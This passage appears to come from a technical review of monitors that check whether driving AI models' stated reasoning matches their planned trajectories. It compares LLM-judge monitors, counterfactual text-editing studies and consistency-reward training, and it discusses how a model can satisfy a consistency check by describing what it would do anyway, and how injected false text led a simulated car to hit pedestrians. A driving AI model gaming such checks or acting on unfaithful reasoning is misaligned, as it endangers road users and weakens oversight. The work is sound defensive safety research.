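Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on the 100 pairs with usable statements. The annotators had labelled 26 of these inconsistent, meaning that the trajectory contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or departed from it materially. For instance, a pair is inconsistent if the model announces a stop but the trajectory only slows the car down.

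The simplest monitor checks whether labels for the stated behaviour and the trajectory match. It recreates a check that NVIDIA used in training, which *Alpamayo-R1* describes. A program converts the trajectory into a sequence of motions from a list of 14 basic ones, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate". It then extracts the intended behaviour from the text and gives the model a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. The reward is 0 if they don't match or the program can't interpret the text. The version by Yu and colleagues identifies manoeuvres in the text with a dictionary of 200 phrases, and motions in the trajectory with thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature. It passes a plan only if the trajectory contains every stated manoeuvre in the right order.

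This method fails on wording that isn't in the dictionary, and it can mistake a bend in the road for a manoeuvre. Reusing a training check as a monitor may also be a problem. A model that has learned to satisfy the check will make fewer of the errors the check can detect, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the check misses.

The second monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model. The judge receives the statement and one waypoint for every 0.8 seconds of the trajectory, with the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration. It returns a score from 1 (the trajectory contradicts the statement) to 5 (a clear match), and the monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2. The judge can handle varied wording, but the positions are relative to the car's initial heading, so it can only estimate how much of the sideways movement comes from the road's curve.

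The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the car's distance from the lane centre at each waypoint, as well as the raw positions. To identify the lane, a program uses a detailed map to list the routes the car could follow from its current position. It then selects the route that best fits the trajectory, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared distances between the waypoints and the lane centre.

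Choosing the route that best fits the trajectory can hide a mismatch at a fork. If the model's stated reasoning is that the car will stay on the motorway but its trajectory takes the exit, the program may select the exit as the reference, and the car will appear well centred in its lane. The judge also receives the change in heading of both the trajectory and the route, which would reveal a sharp turn but perhaps not a shallow slip road. A monitor with its own copy of the navigation instructions could compare the trajectory with the intended route instead.

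### A nudge to the left that ends on the right

The earlier example of a nudge around a trash bin shows how much the reference matters. The model announced a nudge to the left, and these are the car's positions at the start and end of the planned trajectory:

| Measured from | At the start | After 6.4 seconds | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's initial heading | 0 m | 6.58 m to the right | 6.58 m right |
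| The centre of the lane | 0.96 m to the right | 0.54 m to the left | 1.50 m left |

The lane bends to the right. At the start, its centre is 0.96 metres to the left of the car. By the end, it is 0.54 metres to the right of the car, or about 7.12 metres to the right of the initial heading. The lane has therefore moved about 8.08 metres to the right and the car only 6.58, which leaves a nudge of 1.50 metres to the left. (The sum is approximate because the two measurements use slightly different directions.)

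With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor that used raw waypoints raised a false alarm on this plan, and the lane-aware monitor accepted it.

### How well the monitors detected inconsistency

Three measures summarize the results. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of inconsistent plans that cause an alarm. F1 combines them into one number that is high only when both are high:

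F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Yu and colleagues tried four judges: Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a larger open model; Claude Opus 5.5; and Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text. They ran each judge three times, and the table gives the run with the median F1.

| Monitor | Judge | Correct alarms (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
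|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | None | 9 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Raw waypoints | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Raw waypoints | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Raw waypoints | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Raw waypoints | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
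| Lane-aware | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Label matching did very badly. Its F1 was slightly lower than the 0.41 that a monitor would get by raising an alarm on every plan, with a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 1.

Giving the judge lane positions helped more than using a stronger model. The small Qwen model with lane positions outperformed Opus 5.5 with raw waypoints, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Across the four judges, lane positions removed false alarms on 21 plans. In 16 of these, the sideways movement relative to the lane differed by at least a metre from the movement relative to the initial heading, as you would expect if bends had caused the false alarms. However, the lane-aware prompt also had different scoring instructions and examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

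Some of the remaining errors came from judges interpreting words too literally. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was creeping at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. It also rejected a "nudge" of about three metres as too large, although the car stayed in its lane. Other errors came from missing information about traffic. In one case, the stated plan was to keep a distance from a slow vehicle ahead. Qwen raised an alarm because the car sped up from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s, but annotators considered the plan consistent and safe. To check such a plan properly, the monitor needs data on the gap to the other vehicle and how fast that gap is changing.

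### Why statements about speed are hard to check

Unlike "nudge left", "slow down" can be checked without considering the shape of the road, but it doesn't give a target speed or a deadline. Two other studies show the problems these omissions cause.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, another driving simulator. They classified both the stated intention and the action as accelerating, maintaining speed or decelerating, and allowed more than one category when the wording was ambiguous. The two agreed 94 percent of the time when a pedestrian was crossing the road more than 20 metres away, but only 47 percent within 10 metres. When a stopped car blocked the lane, agreement fell from 96 percent beyond 20 metres to 13 percent between 10 and 20 metres.

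Much of this disagreement was harmless. The car braked early and was already moving very slowly while the text still said to slow down. A monitor that checks for a drop in speed would raise a false alarm here, even though the car had already slowed as stated. It could avoid this by accepting "slow down" whenever the car is already slow enough for the situation. CARLA's images also differ from the real footage on which NVIDIA trained the model, so the percentages may not apply to real roads.

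Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, studied the predecessor model on 100 recorded scenes, with three runs of each. They used keywords to identify the stated action and simple thresholds to test the trajectory. A "stop", for example, had to end below 0.5 m/s, a test that the creeping car Qwen rejected would have passed. When the model's stated action was a stop, the car kept going in 37.9 percent of cases.

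Some of these may have been unfinished stops. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 25 m/s needs 8.3 seconds to stop, so it is still travelling at 5.8 m/s when a 6.4-second trajectory ends. The test for turns requires only that the car move more than a metre sideways in the stated direction, so the car in the trash-bin example would pass as turning right.

Mayumu and colleagues also report an average consistency score of only 0.483. This score is hard to interpret because each of the four actions they report separately, including stopping, was consistent at least 62 percent of the time.

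### Whether inconsistent plans were dangerous

A plan can be inconsistent with its stated reasoning and still be safe, so the annotators in the study by Yu and colleagues also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard, regardless of the text. Nine of the 100 trajectories with usable statements were unsafe, and seven of those were inconsistent. Of the inconsistent trajectories, 27 percent were unsafe, compared with 3 percent of the consistent ones. The association is clear, but nine cases are very few, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of unsafe trajectories that are inconsistent runs from roughly 45 to 94 percent.

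To get more unsafe cases, the researchers ran the model in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and selected pairs that combined a usable statement with an unsafe trajectory. Fifteen pairs remained after two annotators resolved their disagreements, and in ten of them the statement was inconsistent with the trajectory.

They also compared their monitors with two that don't use the text. SelfOracle, which they tried in two versions, raises an alarm when the camera images look unlike its training images. The time-headway monitor raises one when any other road user is inside the area the car could reach in two seconds. At 25 m/s this area extends 50 metres ahead, and it widens by up to 6 metres on each side.

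| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Unsafe plans flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple version | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Time headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Label matching | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Raw waypoints, four judges | 5–6 | 28–44 | 7–9 |
| Lane-aware, four judges | 7 | 18–38 | 7–10 |

The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe plans that were inconsistent, whichever judge was used, but it had no clear advantage over raw waypoints in the hazardous scenes. Most inconsistencies in this collection were harmless, so even a perfect consistency check would flag 19 safe plans along with those seven. The best lane-aware monitor flagged 18 safe plans.

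The comparison is weaker evidence that checking the text is better than checking safety directly, because neither baseline tests whether the planned trajectory will hit something. The methods based on following distances and reachable sets do test this. Yu and colleagues describe their baselines as simple reference points and say that AlpaSim doesn't provide some of the information that stronger safety monitors need, such as the state of traffic lights.

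The results also exclude plans whose statements the annotators rejected as unusable. These plans included eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full collection of 150, and how the monitors would perform on them is unknown. If the model fails to detect an oncoming car, for example, its text and trajectory can match even though the manoeuvre is dangerous.

### The time a verdict takes

Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds in this setup. The table shows how long the monitors took to check a plan and how far a car would travel at 25 m/s in that time. Yu and colleagues could not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, because they used a service that processes requests in batches.

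| Monitor | Typical time per verdict | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 0.0021 s | 0.05 m |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.102 s | 2.6 m |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 94 m |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 763 m |

The car in the earlier braking example needs 59.6 metres to stop, and waiting for DeepSeek's verdict would increase that distance to 153 metres. Five percent of its verdicts took longer than 12.3 seconds, nearly twice the duration of the trajectory. Running many copies of the judge in parallel would let the monitor check every plan, but each verdict would still arrive 3.75 seconds late.

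A much simpler check would often be faster. If the model outputs "keep lane" but plans a smooth five-second lane change, the car is about 3.1 metres to the left and almost at the centre of the next lane by the time DeepSeek returns its result. A monitor that only checks whether the car has moved more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre would raise an alarm after 1.4 seconds.

Most of the delay comes from the text the judges generate before they answer. DeepSeek produced an average of 691 tokens (words or parts of words) per verdict and Qwen 4,757, while Jev produces none. That makes Jev fast enough to check nearly every plan, but half of its alarms were false. Jev's measured times include sending each request to a remote server, which a car could not rely on in a tunnel. None of the judges' times include preparing the lane data.

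Yu and colleagues did not test label matching with lane positions, though it seems an obvious candidate. A fast language model could pick the manoeuvre from a fixed list, and ordinary code could do the geometry. In the trash-bin example, the code would need only subtraction once the model had picked "nudge left".

### Reducing false alarms

The designer can choose which scores trigger an alarm. With Opus 5.5 and lane positions, raising an alarm only at a score of 1 catches seven of the 26 inconsistent plans, with one false alarm. Raising it at scores of 1 or 2 catches 21, with four false alarms, and raising it at scores of 1, 2 or 3 catches 25, with 17 false alarms.

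Yu and colleagues suggest the strictest setting for a disruptive response, such as switching to the fallback, and a loose one for recording the plan for later review. A monitor could use both settings and choose its response based on the score. They measured these effects on the same plans they used to evaluate the monitors, so a designer would need fresh data to choose a setting.

Another option is to wait for a second alarm. The model replaces its plan so often that it may correct an inconsistency before the car acts on it. The researchers tested this with Qwen on the 92 plans that had enough history, 25 of them inconsistent:

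| Rule | Inconsistent plans caught (of 25) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 22 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Two in a row | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Three in a row | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

Requiring two alarms in a row removed most false alarms but left seven more inconsistent plans undetected, so F1 barely changed (0.70 to 0.71). Requiring a third brought no further benefit. Majority voting over three or five plans reduced both precision and recall.

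Waiting for the second alarm would add only 0.1 seconds if the monitor could check every plan in time. Qwen is far too slow for that, so the test shows what the rule could do with a faster judge. Part of the improvement might come from averaging out variation in the judge's answers between runs. Asking the judge twice about the same plan would be a useful comparison.

### Acting on a mismatch

Yu and colleagues applied their monitors to recorded plans, so no alarm changed how the car drove, and their results can't show whether intervening would have prevented a collision or caused one through needless braking. They also tested only one driving model. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a successor more than three times as large, trained on about 3.7 million reasoning examples, compared with 3 million for Alpamayo 1.5. The larger model's statements may be more reliable, or its errors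 may be harder to spot.

In robotics, *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a check of this kind to choose a robot's actions. The robot's model writes a plan and then generates several possible action sequences. A simulation predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model selects the one that best matches the written plan. A driving model could likewise generate several trajectories from one statement, but choosing the best match would be harmful when the statement is wrong. If the statement proposed overtaking into the path of an oncoming car, the check would favour the trajectory that most closely followed that plan. Each trajectory would therefore have to pass a safety check first.

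It may be better to make the model's statement easier to check. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) trains a model to state one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a number, which is the stopping distance for a stop and the final speed for the others. A fixed rule can extract the same decision and number from any trajectory. If the model commits to slowing to 15 m/s and the trajectory ends at 22 m/s, a monitor can detect the mismatch without a language model.

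Zhang and colleagues report that the decision and trajectory disagreed only 1.8 percent of the time, compared with the vast majority of frames in MindDrive, an earlier model with a similar design. The training penalizes disagreement as measured by the fixed rule, so the low figure may overstate how consistent the two would seem to a person. Nothing enforces the rule while the car drives, so a monitor would still have to apply it.

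The format covers only speed, so it would not reveal an undeclared lane change. The model also uses its own perception of the scene to decide which actions are safe. If it fails to detect a stopped lorry, it can commit to keeping its speed and plan a trajectory that matches that commitment.

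## Testing whether stated reasoning governs the trajectory

A driving model's text and trajectory can agree because the text shaped the trajectory, or because the model derived both from the same camera images. A consistency check can't distinguish these cases. If the text shapes the trajectory, a false statement can cause a dangerous maneuver. If it doesn't, a correct statement about a red light is little evidence that the car will stop.

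Researchers test whether the stated reasoning governs the trajectory by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. They can replace the model's text and compute a new trajectory from the same images and recent motion of the car. They can also erase an object from the images and let the model generate both the text and the trajectory again.

### Agreement without influence

Agreement between a driving model's stated decision and its action can be misleading. ORION answers three questions about the scene before it plans. In CARLA simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, its stated speed decision matched its action at least 74 percent of the time in every scenario and at every distance. But when they replaced its answers with text that described a pedestrian blocking the lane and gave an instruction to stop, the planned path over the next three seconds became 0.19 metres longer. When they inserted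 this text throughout a drive, the car's average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 m/s.

One passage that ORION had generated itself did slow the car, shortening the path by 0.43 metres. But the same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated 150 times in each answer shortened it by 3.7 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. The agreement between text and trajectory must come mostly from the images, which influence both.

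Disagreement between a model's text and its actions can also mislead, because the text may still affect the driving. Alpamayo 1.5's text and action often disagreed as it approached a stopped car, yet the same researchers found that the meaning of its text does affect its driving. Mayumu and colleagues found that the earlier Alpamayo model often kept going after announcing a stop, which shows that the text didn't fully control the trajectory, but it may still have had some effect.

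### Editing the text of four models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning and then its trajectory as one sequence of tokens. The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, used 799 scenes from one collection of real driving data (DriveLM) and 349 from another (PhysicalAI-AV). They made five edits to each model's own text:

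- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- **Negate:** use a fixed template to reverse the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes continuing at the current speed.
- **Swap:** insert a decision from another scene.

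A model might react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase

Displacement is the average distance between matching waypoints on the new trajectory and the model's original one. To compare models, the researchers divided each edit's effect by the displacement from blanking the cameras, and the table shows the results as percentages. Rewriting the decision had the largest effect of any edit on Alpamayo 1.5, at 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved that model's trajectory by 3.28 metres, which gives 19.46 percent.

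| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Rewrite | Negate | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 14 |

Removing the text changed the trajectories of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Removing its text moved the trajectory no more than a paraphrase did, but all three changes of meaning had clear effects. This suggests that the model can usually produce its normal plan from the images alone, but that a wrong statement can make it deviate from that plan.

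Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling between text and action as weak. Whether 19 percent is weak depends on how far the trajectory should have moved. Changing a one-metre nudge to the left into one to the right would move the endpoint two metres if the model followed the edit fully. Rewriting the text moved the endpoint by an average of 2.09 metres (22.6 percent of the camera-blanking displacement). But if a car travelling at 10 m/s followed an instruction to stop, braking at 3 m/s², its position after 6.4 seconds would be 47 metres short of where it would otherwise have been. An average over both types of edit can't show how well the model followed either. The measure also ignores direction, so a trajectory that moved the wrong way would count as much as one that followed the new text.

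The same researchers used an image-editing model to erase objects that the driving models had cited as reasons for their decisions, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. They produced edited images for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo 1.5. In all three models tested this way, the new text no longer cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. The trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's statement changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Even if the text and trajectory had changed together, the new images could have caused both changes.

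### Left of the lane or left of the initial heading

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited text with its trajectory. When the text described a planned move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1. At face value, the Alpamayo models' statements predict the side no better than chance. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV.

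However, the paper doesn't specify what the endpoint's sideways position is measured from. The Alpamayo models output positions relative to the car's initial position and heading, while *Alpamayo-R1* defines nudges and lane changes relative to the lane. If the researchers used the output positions directly, a bend in the road could reverse the result. The trash-bin trajectory described earlier would then count as a contradiction, because it moves left within its lane but ends to the right of the initial heading.

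A road that most drivers would call straight can bend enough to cancel a one-metre nudge. Over a distance *s*, a bend of radius *R* moves the lane sideways by about *s*²/(2*R*). A car at 10 m/s covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a bend with a radius of about 2,050 metres moves the lane sideways by one metre in that time.

Even if distance is measured from the lane centre, the final distance could miss a nudge, because a nudge is temporary and the car may be back in the centre of its lane by the end of the trajectory. The largest distance from the lane centre would be a better test.

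Bends in the road may not explain the whole result. If they were equally common in both directions and unrelated to the text, they would scatter the endpoints, but the median endpoint for "left" statements should still be to the left of the median for "right" statements, by about two metres if each nudge were one metre. For Alpamayo 1.5, the medians were 0.01 metres apart. This could be due to chance, because bends can scatter the endpoints by several metres and there were only 155 scenes, or to cars having already returned to the lane centre.

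AutoVLA's medians on DriveLM were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements described turns at junctions. A turn looks the same in both frames, so part of the difference between the models may come from comparing turns with nudges.

The figure of 71 in 155 probably understates how well Alpamayo 1.5's text matches its trajectories. Annotators working with Yu and colleagues judged 100 of the same model's plans and found only 26 inconsistent. Those plans came from other scenes, covered speed as well as direction and had usable statements, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Recalculating the KAIST figures relative to the lane would show whether 71 in 155 is too low.

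### How far the studies conflict

Nguyen and colleagues describe Alpamayo 1.5's text as strongly causal, which seems to contradict the KAIST study. When the road was empty, they inserted sentences telling the model to accelerate on a clear road, or to stop for a pedestrian or a car in its lane. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text, which left each plan unchanged. The table shows how each text changed the distance travelled.

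| Inserted text | Single plan, urban road, after 2 s | Single plan, suburban road, after 2 s | Text inserted throughout the drive, urban road, after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0 m | 0 m | −0.6 m (not significant) |
| Accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.2 m (not significant) |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −20.1 m |

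The text changed the plans in the intended direction, but only slightly. A car travelling at 8 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² for an obstacle would travel six metres less in two seconds, so the reduction of 0.39 metres is about 7 percent of what braking would produce. The effect became large over the drive because the false text reappeared at every step. A false statement present for only one plan would probably have little effect.

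These effects are similar in size to those in the KAIST study. A path that is 0.39 metres shorter after two seconds corresponds to extra braking of about 0.2 m/s², which would move the endpoint by four metres if it continued for the full 6.4 seconds. When the KAIST researchers rewrote the decision, the endpoint moved by about two metres on average. The comparison is rough because the edits and scenes differed, but much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Nguyen and colleagues compared the effect with zero, while Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of blanking the cameras.

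The simulator may account for the rest. NVIDIA did not train the model on images like CARLA's, so the images probably have less influence and the text more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. They also tested only statements about speed, so their results don't show whether "nudge left" has as much influence as "stop".

In their most worrying test, there was a real obstacle on the road, but the text inserted into the model said that the road was clear. The car always stopped without that text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car. Four trials per condition are too few to estimate a crash rate, and the text was false throughout each drive. Still, the test shows that a false statement can override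 the camera input, at least when the obstacle is small or off to one side.

One result is harder to reconcile with either study. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and inserted five incompatible statements, such as one to brake for a red light and one to turn left. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory did not change, even when they hid the camera images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as the main source of information. The trajectory would also stay the same if the inserted text never reached the part of the network that produces it. The technique did affect another driving model, OpenREAD, once they hid the images. The test used a single scene, so it carries much less weight than a measurable effect across hundreds of scenes.

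Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Models that answered better didn't produce more accurate trajectories (the correlation was about −0.1). This is a comparison between models, so it doesn't test whether a model's text influences its own trajectory.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its trajectory, usually less than the images do, but enough to be dangerous if a false statement persists.

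### Disturbing the other inputs

Researchers can also alter the model's other inputs and observe which output changes. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, falsified the record of the car's recent motion, which their models received as text. In one scene, the car was waiting at a red light. The model's reasoning still correctly called for it to stay stopped, but the planned trajectory followed the false record instead and had the car start moving.

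A consistency check would catch this failure because the text remained correct. But if a camera fault caused matching errors in both outputs, the check would pass the plan.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied camera faults with the original Alpamayo model. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes with clean images and then with eight disturbances: four levels of random noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening (*When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026). When a disturbance changed the model's explanation, the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same.

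This correlation doesn't show that the new text caused the new trajectory, because both depend on the images and thick fog could change each separately. A monitor can use the text as a warning sign without that causal link, but it needs something to compare the text with. The researchers had a clean version of every image, which a car driving through fog doesn't have. The car could compare its current explanation with the one from a moment earlier, but the scene may also have changed in that time.

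### Training for agreement

NVIDIA's method for making text and trajectory agree, described in *Alpamayo-R1*, is a final stage of reinforcement learning. Earlier stages teach the model to imitate example texts and trajectories, and they don't explicitly penalize a mismatch between the two. In the final stage, the model produces several answers for the same scene, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score has three parts:

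- a language model's grade for how well the text matches a reference text
- the consistency reward for text and trajectory that match
- a trajectory score based on closeness to the human driver's path, collisions and smoothness

The paper reports that this stage improved consistency by 37 percent.

A model can earn the consistency reward by driving as its text describes, or by writing text that describes what it was going to do anyway. The intervention studies suggest that at least some of the improvement comes from the text gaining influence. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had gone through only the imitation stages, while Alpamayo 1.5 had also had reinforcement learning. Negating the decision had an effect of 3 percent on Alpamayo-R1 and 18 percent on Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that text about stopping shortened Alpamayo-R1's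 path by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres.

The reward may not account for all of the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in their final training.

The stated reasoning might also match the trajectory less closely in driving than in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the version of the trajectory that the language model writes as tokens, but the car follows the version that the action expert produces. Consistency learned on the token version may carry over only partly.

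Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward makes Alpamayo 1.5 worse at hypothetical questions because it ties the model's text to explanations of ordinary driving. Alpamayo answered 37 percent of their questions correctly, compared with 71 percent for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family NVIDIA built Alpamayo on. Random guessing would score 46 percent. They base this explanation on three models with different rewards and did not retrain any of them to test it. They also marked answers wrong when their program couldn't read them, which may have lowered Alpamayo's score.

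*Commit2Drive*, whose declarations consist of a speed decision and a number, uses a more direct method. Zhang and colleagues point out that if each training scene has only one correct trajectory, the planner can predict it from the scene and ignore the decision. They therefore create a trajectory for every decision that is safe and legal in a scene by changing the speed along the recorded path. The planner sees the same scene with "keep" and with "slow", each paired with a different trajectory, so it has to use the decision to tell them apart. Without these extra trajectories, the rate of mismatches rose from 2 to 25 percent.

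They also changed the decision, and the trajectory followed in at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for the earlier model MindDrive. This is much stronger evidence of influence than any of the studies found for free text. The result applies to four speed decisions that reach the planner through a dedicated channel, not to the sentences the model writes around them.

The model's mismatch rate of 1.8 percent comes from ten of the benchmark's 220 routes. The car's actual motion over the next few seconds differed from the declared decision far more often, in 52.4 percent of frames. The researchers attribute this to replanning, which replaces each plan before the car completes it. An execution check that compared the car's motion with each declaration over three seconds would therefore raise an alarm in about half of frames, even when nothing was wrong.

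### Whether agreement remains a useful warning sign

None of these studies measures how well a consistency check detects dangerous plans before and after training for agreement, so the likely effect of that training on detection can only be inferred. A hypothetical example shows what the effect depends on.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 plans, of which 20 are unsafe. Before training, the text and trajectory disagree in 12 of the unsafe plans and 150 of the safe ones, so the check misses eight unsafe plans and raises 150 false alarms. After training, they disagree in only three of the unsafe plans and 15 of the safe ones. False alarms have fallen by 90 percent, but nine unsafe plans that used to trigger an alarm no longer do, and the important question is why.

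The same rate of agreement can result from safe or unsafe plans. If the text was right in those nine cases and the trajectory now follows it, the plans have become safe and the check still misses only eight. If the text was wrong, or if the model learned to describe its unsafe trajectory accurately, the plans are still unsafe and the check now misses 17.

How to handle a conflict between the text and the trajectory depends on which is more often wrong. When Zhang and colleagues examined such conflicts in MindDrive on recorded frames, the text was wrong in 71 percent of them and the trajectory in 13 percent. Forcing that model's trajectories to match its existing text would have spoiled many good plans, and a monitor that raised an alarm at every conflict would have rejected mostly good trajectories.

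Some evidence suggests that agreement between the stated reasoning and the trajectory stays useful after a model is trained for consistency. Yu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 after it had undergone reinforcement learning for consistency, and its inconsistent trajectories were still unsafe far more often than its consistent ones. However, this result is based on only nine unsafe trajectories and excludes plans with unusable statements, where a false statement could pass the check because the trajectory matches it.

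A direct test would be to run copies of a model saved before and after the consistency training on the same hazardous scenes, and count each copy's unsafe plans in which text and trajectory agree. If that number rose after training, the training would have made unsafe plans harder for the monitor to detect, even if the published mismatch rate had fallen.

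## Designing the monitor so that a false declaration does little harm

Training a driving model until its text and trajectory agree doesn't make either of them correct. A monitor that uses declared intent will sometimes receive false declarations, so its designer has to decide how much a false declaration can change the monitor's output.

### How declarations go wrong

Declarations fail in four main ways:

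- The planner and the monitor share a mistaken view of the road. Suppose both rely on a perception system that has missed an overturned lorry. The planner declares "keep lane" and plans a straight path, the two match, and the car hits the lorry.
- The label is stale. The planner completes a lane change, but the message that should replace "change lane left" with "keep lane" never arrives. If a steering fault then makes the car drift left, the monitor treats the drift as another lane change.
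- The text does not describe the plan. A driving model writes that it will stop for a pedestrian, but its trajectory continues over the crossing. As the experiments with edited text showed, a model's stated reasoning may have little influence on its trajectory.
- Someone has tampered with a component or a message, so that the monitor receives "keep lane" when the planner has chosen a lane change.

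Time limits help with stale labels, and consistency checks help with text that contradicts the trajectory, but neither will reveal the missing lorry. A consistency check can also catch an altered label if it uses the same trajectory as the controller.

### A declaration may tighten limits but not loosen them

The main design rule is that a declaration may make the monitor stricter but never more permissive. Let *S* be the set of plans that pass a safety check that ignores the declaration, and let *M*(*d*) be the set of plans that match the declaration *d*. A monitor that requires both accepts only the plans in

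*S* ∩ *M*(*d*)

Whatever the planner declares, every plan in the accepted set is also in *S*, the set of plans that pass the safety check. A false declaration can therefore remove plans from the accepted set, but it can't add one that the safety check would reject.

This makes the monitor at least as strict as the safety check alone, though a false declaration is still less useful than a true one. In the earlier example of a drifting car, a false "change lane left" label delays the alarm from one second to eight. The alarm would also take eight seconds with no label, so the car loses only the extra protection a true label would have given.

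A false declaration can do harm if it determines which safety limits the monitor applies. In the overtaking simulations by Harper and colleagues, a monitor that assumed an aggressive style would have accepted the gap that led to a near miss. A planner that wrongly declared "aggressive" could cause the same error. Calculating the required gap from the planned trajectory avoids this, because the controller follows the trajectory and not the declared style.

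A label can still select a limit on sideways movement, as long as that limit is no wider than the one that applies without a label. The "evade" label described earlier is acceptable only if the collision and friction checks keep running.

The monitor should allow an exception to a traffic rule only when its own measurements support the exception. For example, before letting the car cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it could require its own radar to show that the van has not moved for 20 seconds and that the oncoming lane is clear. A van waiting in a queue might also meet these conditions, so the monitor has to continue its collision check throughout the manoeuvre.

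Requiring both checks increases false alarms, because each check adds its own. About one in five of the safe plans that Yu and colleagues examined contradicted the stated reasoning. The monitor could therefore respond to a mismatch alone by requesting a new plan or slowing the car gently, and use the fallback only when a plan fails the safety check.

The fallback itself should not have to match the declaration. Otherwise, a planner that wrongly declared "keep speed" could block an emergency stop.

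### Giving the safety check its own view of the road

The rule is only as reliable as the safety check. If the check uses the planner's object list and that list omits a lorry, *S* includes the plan that hits the lorry.

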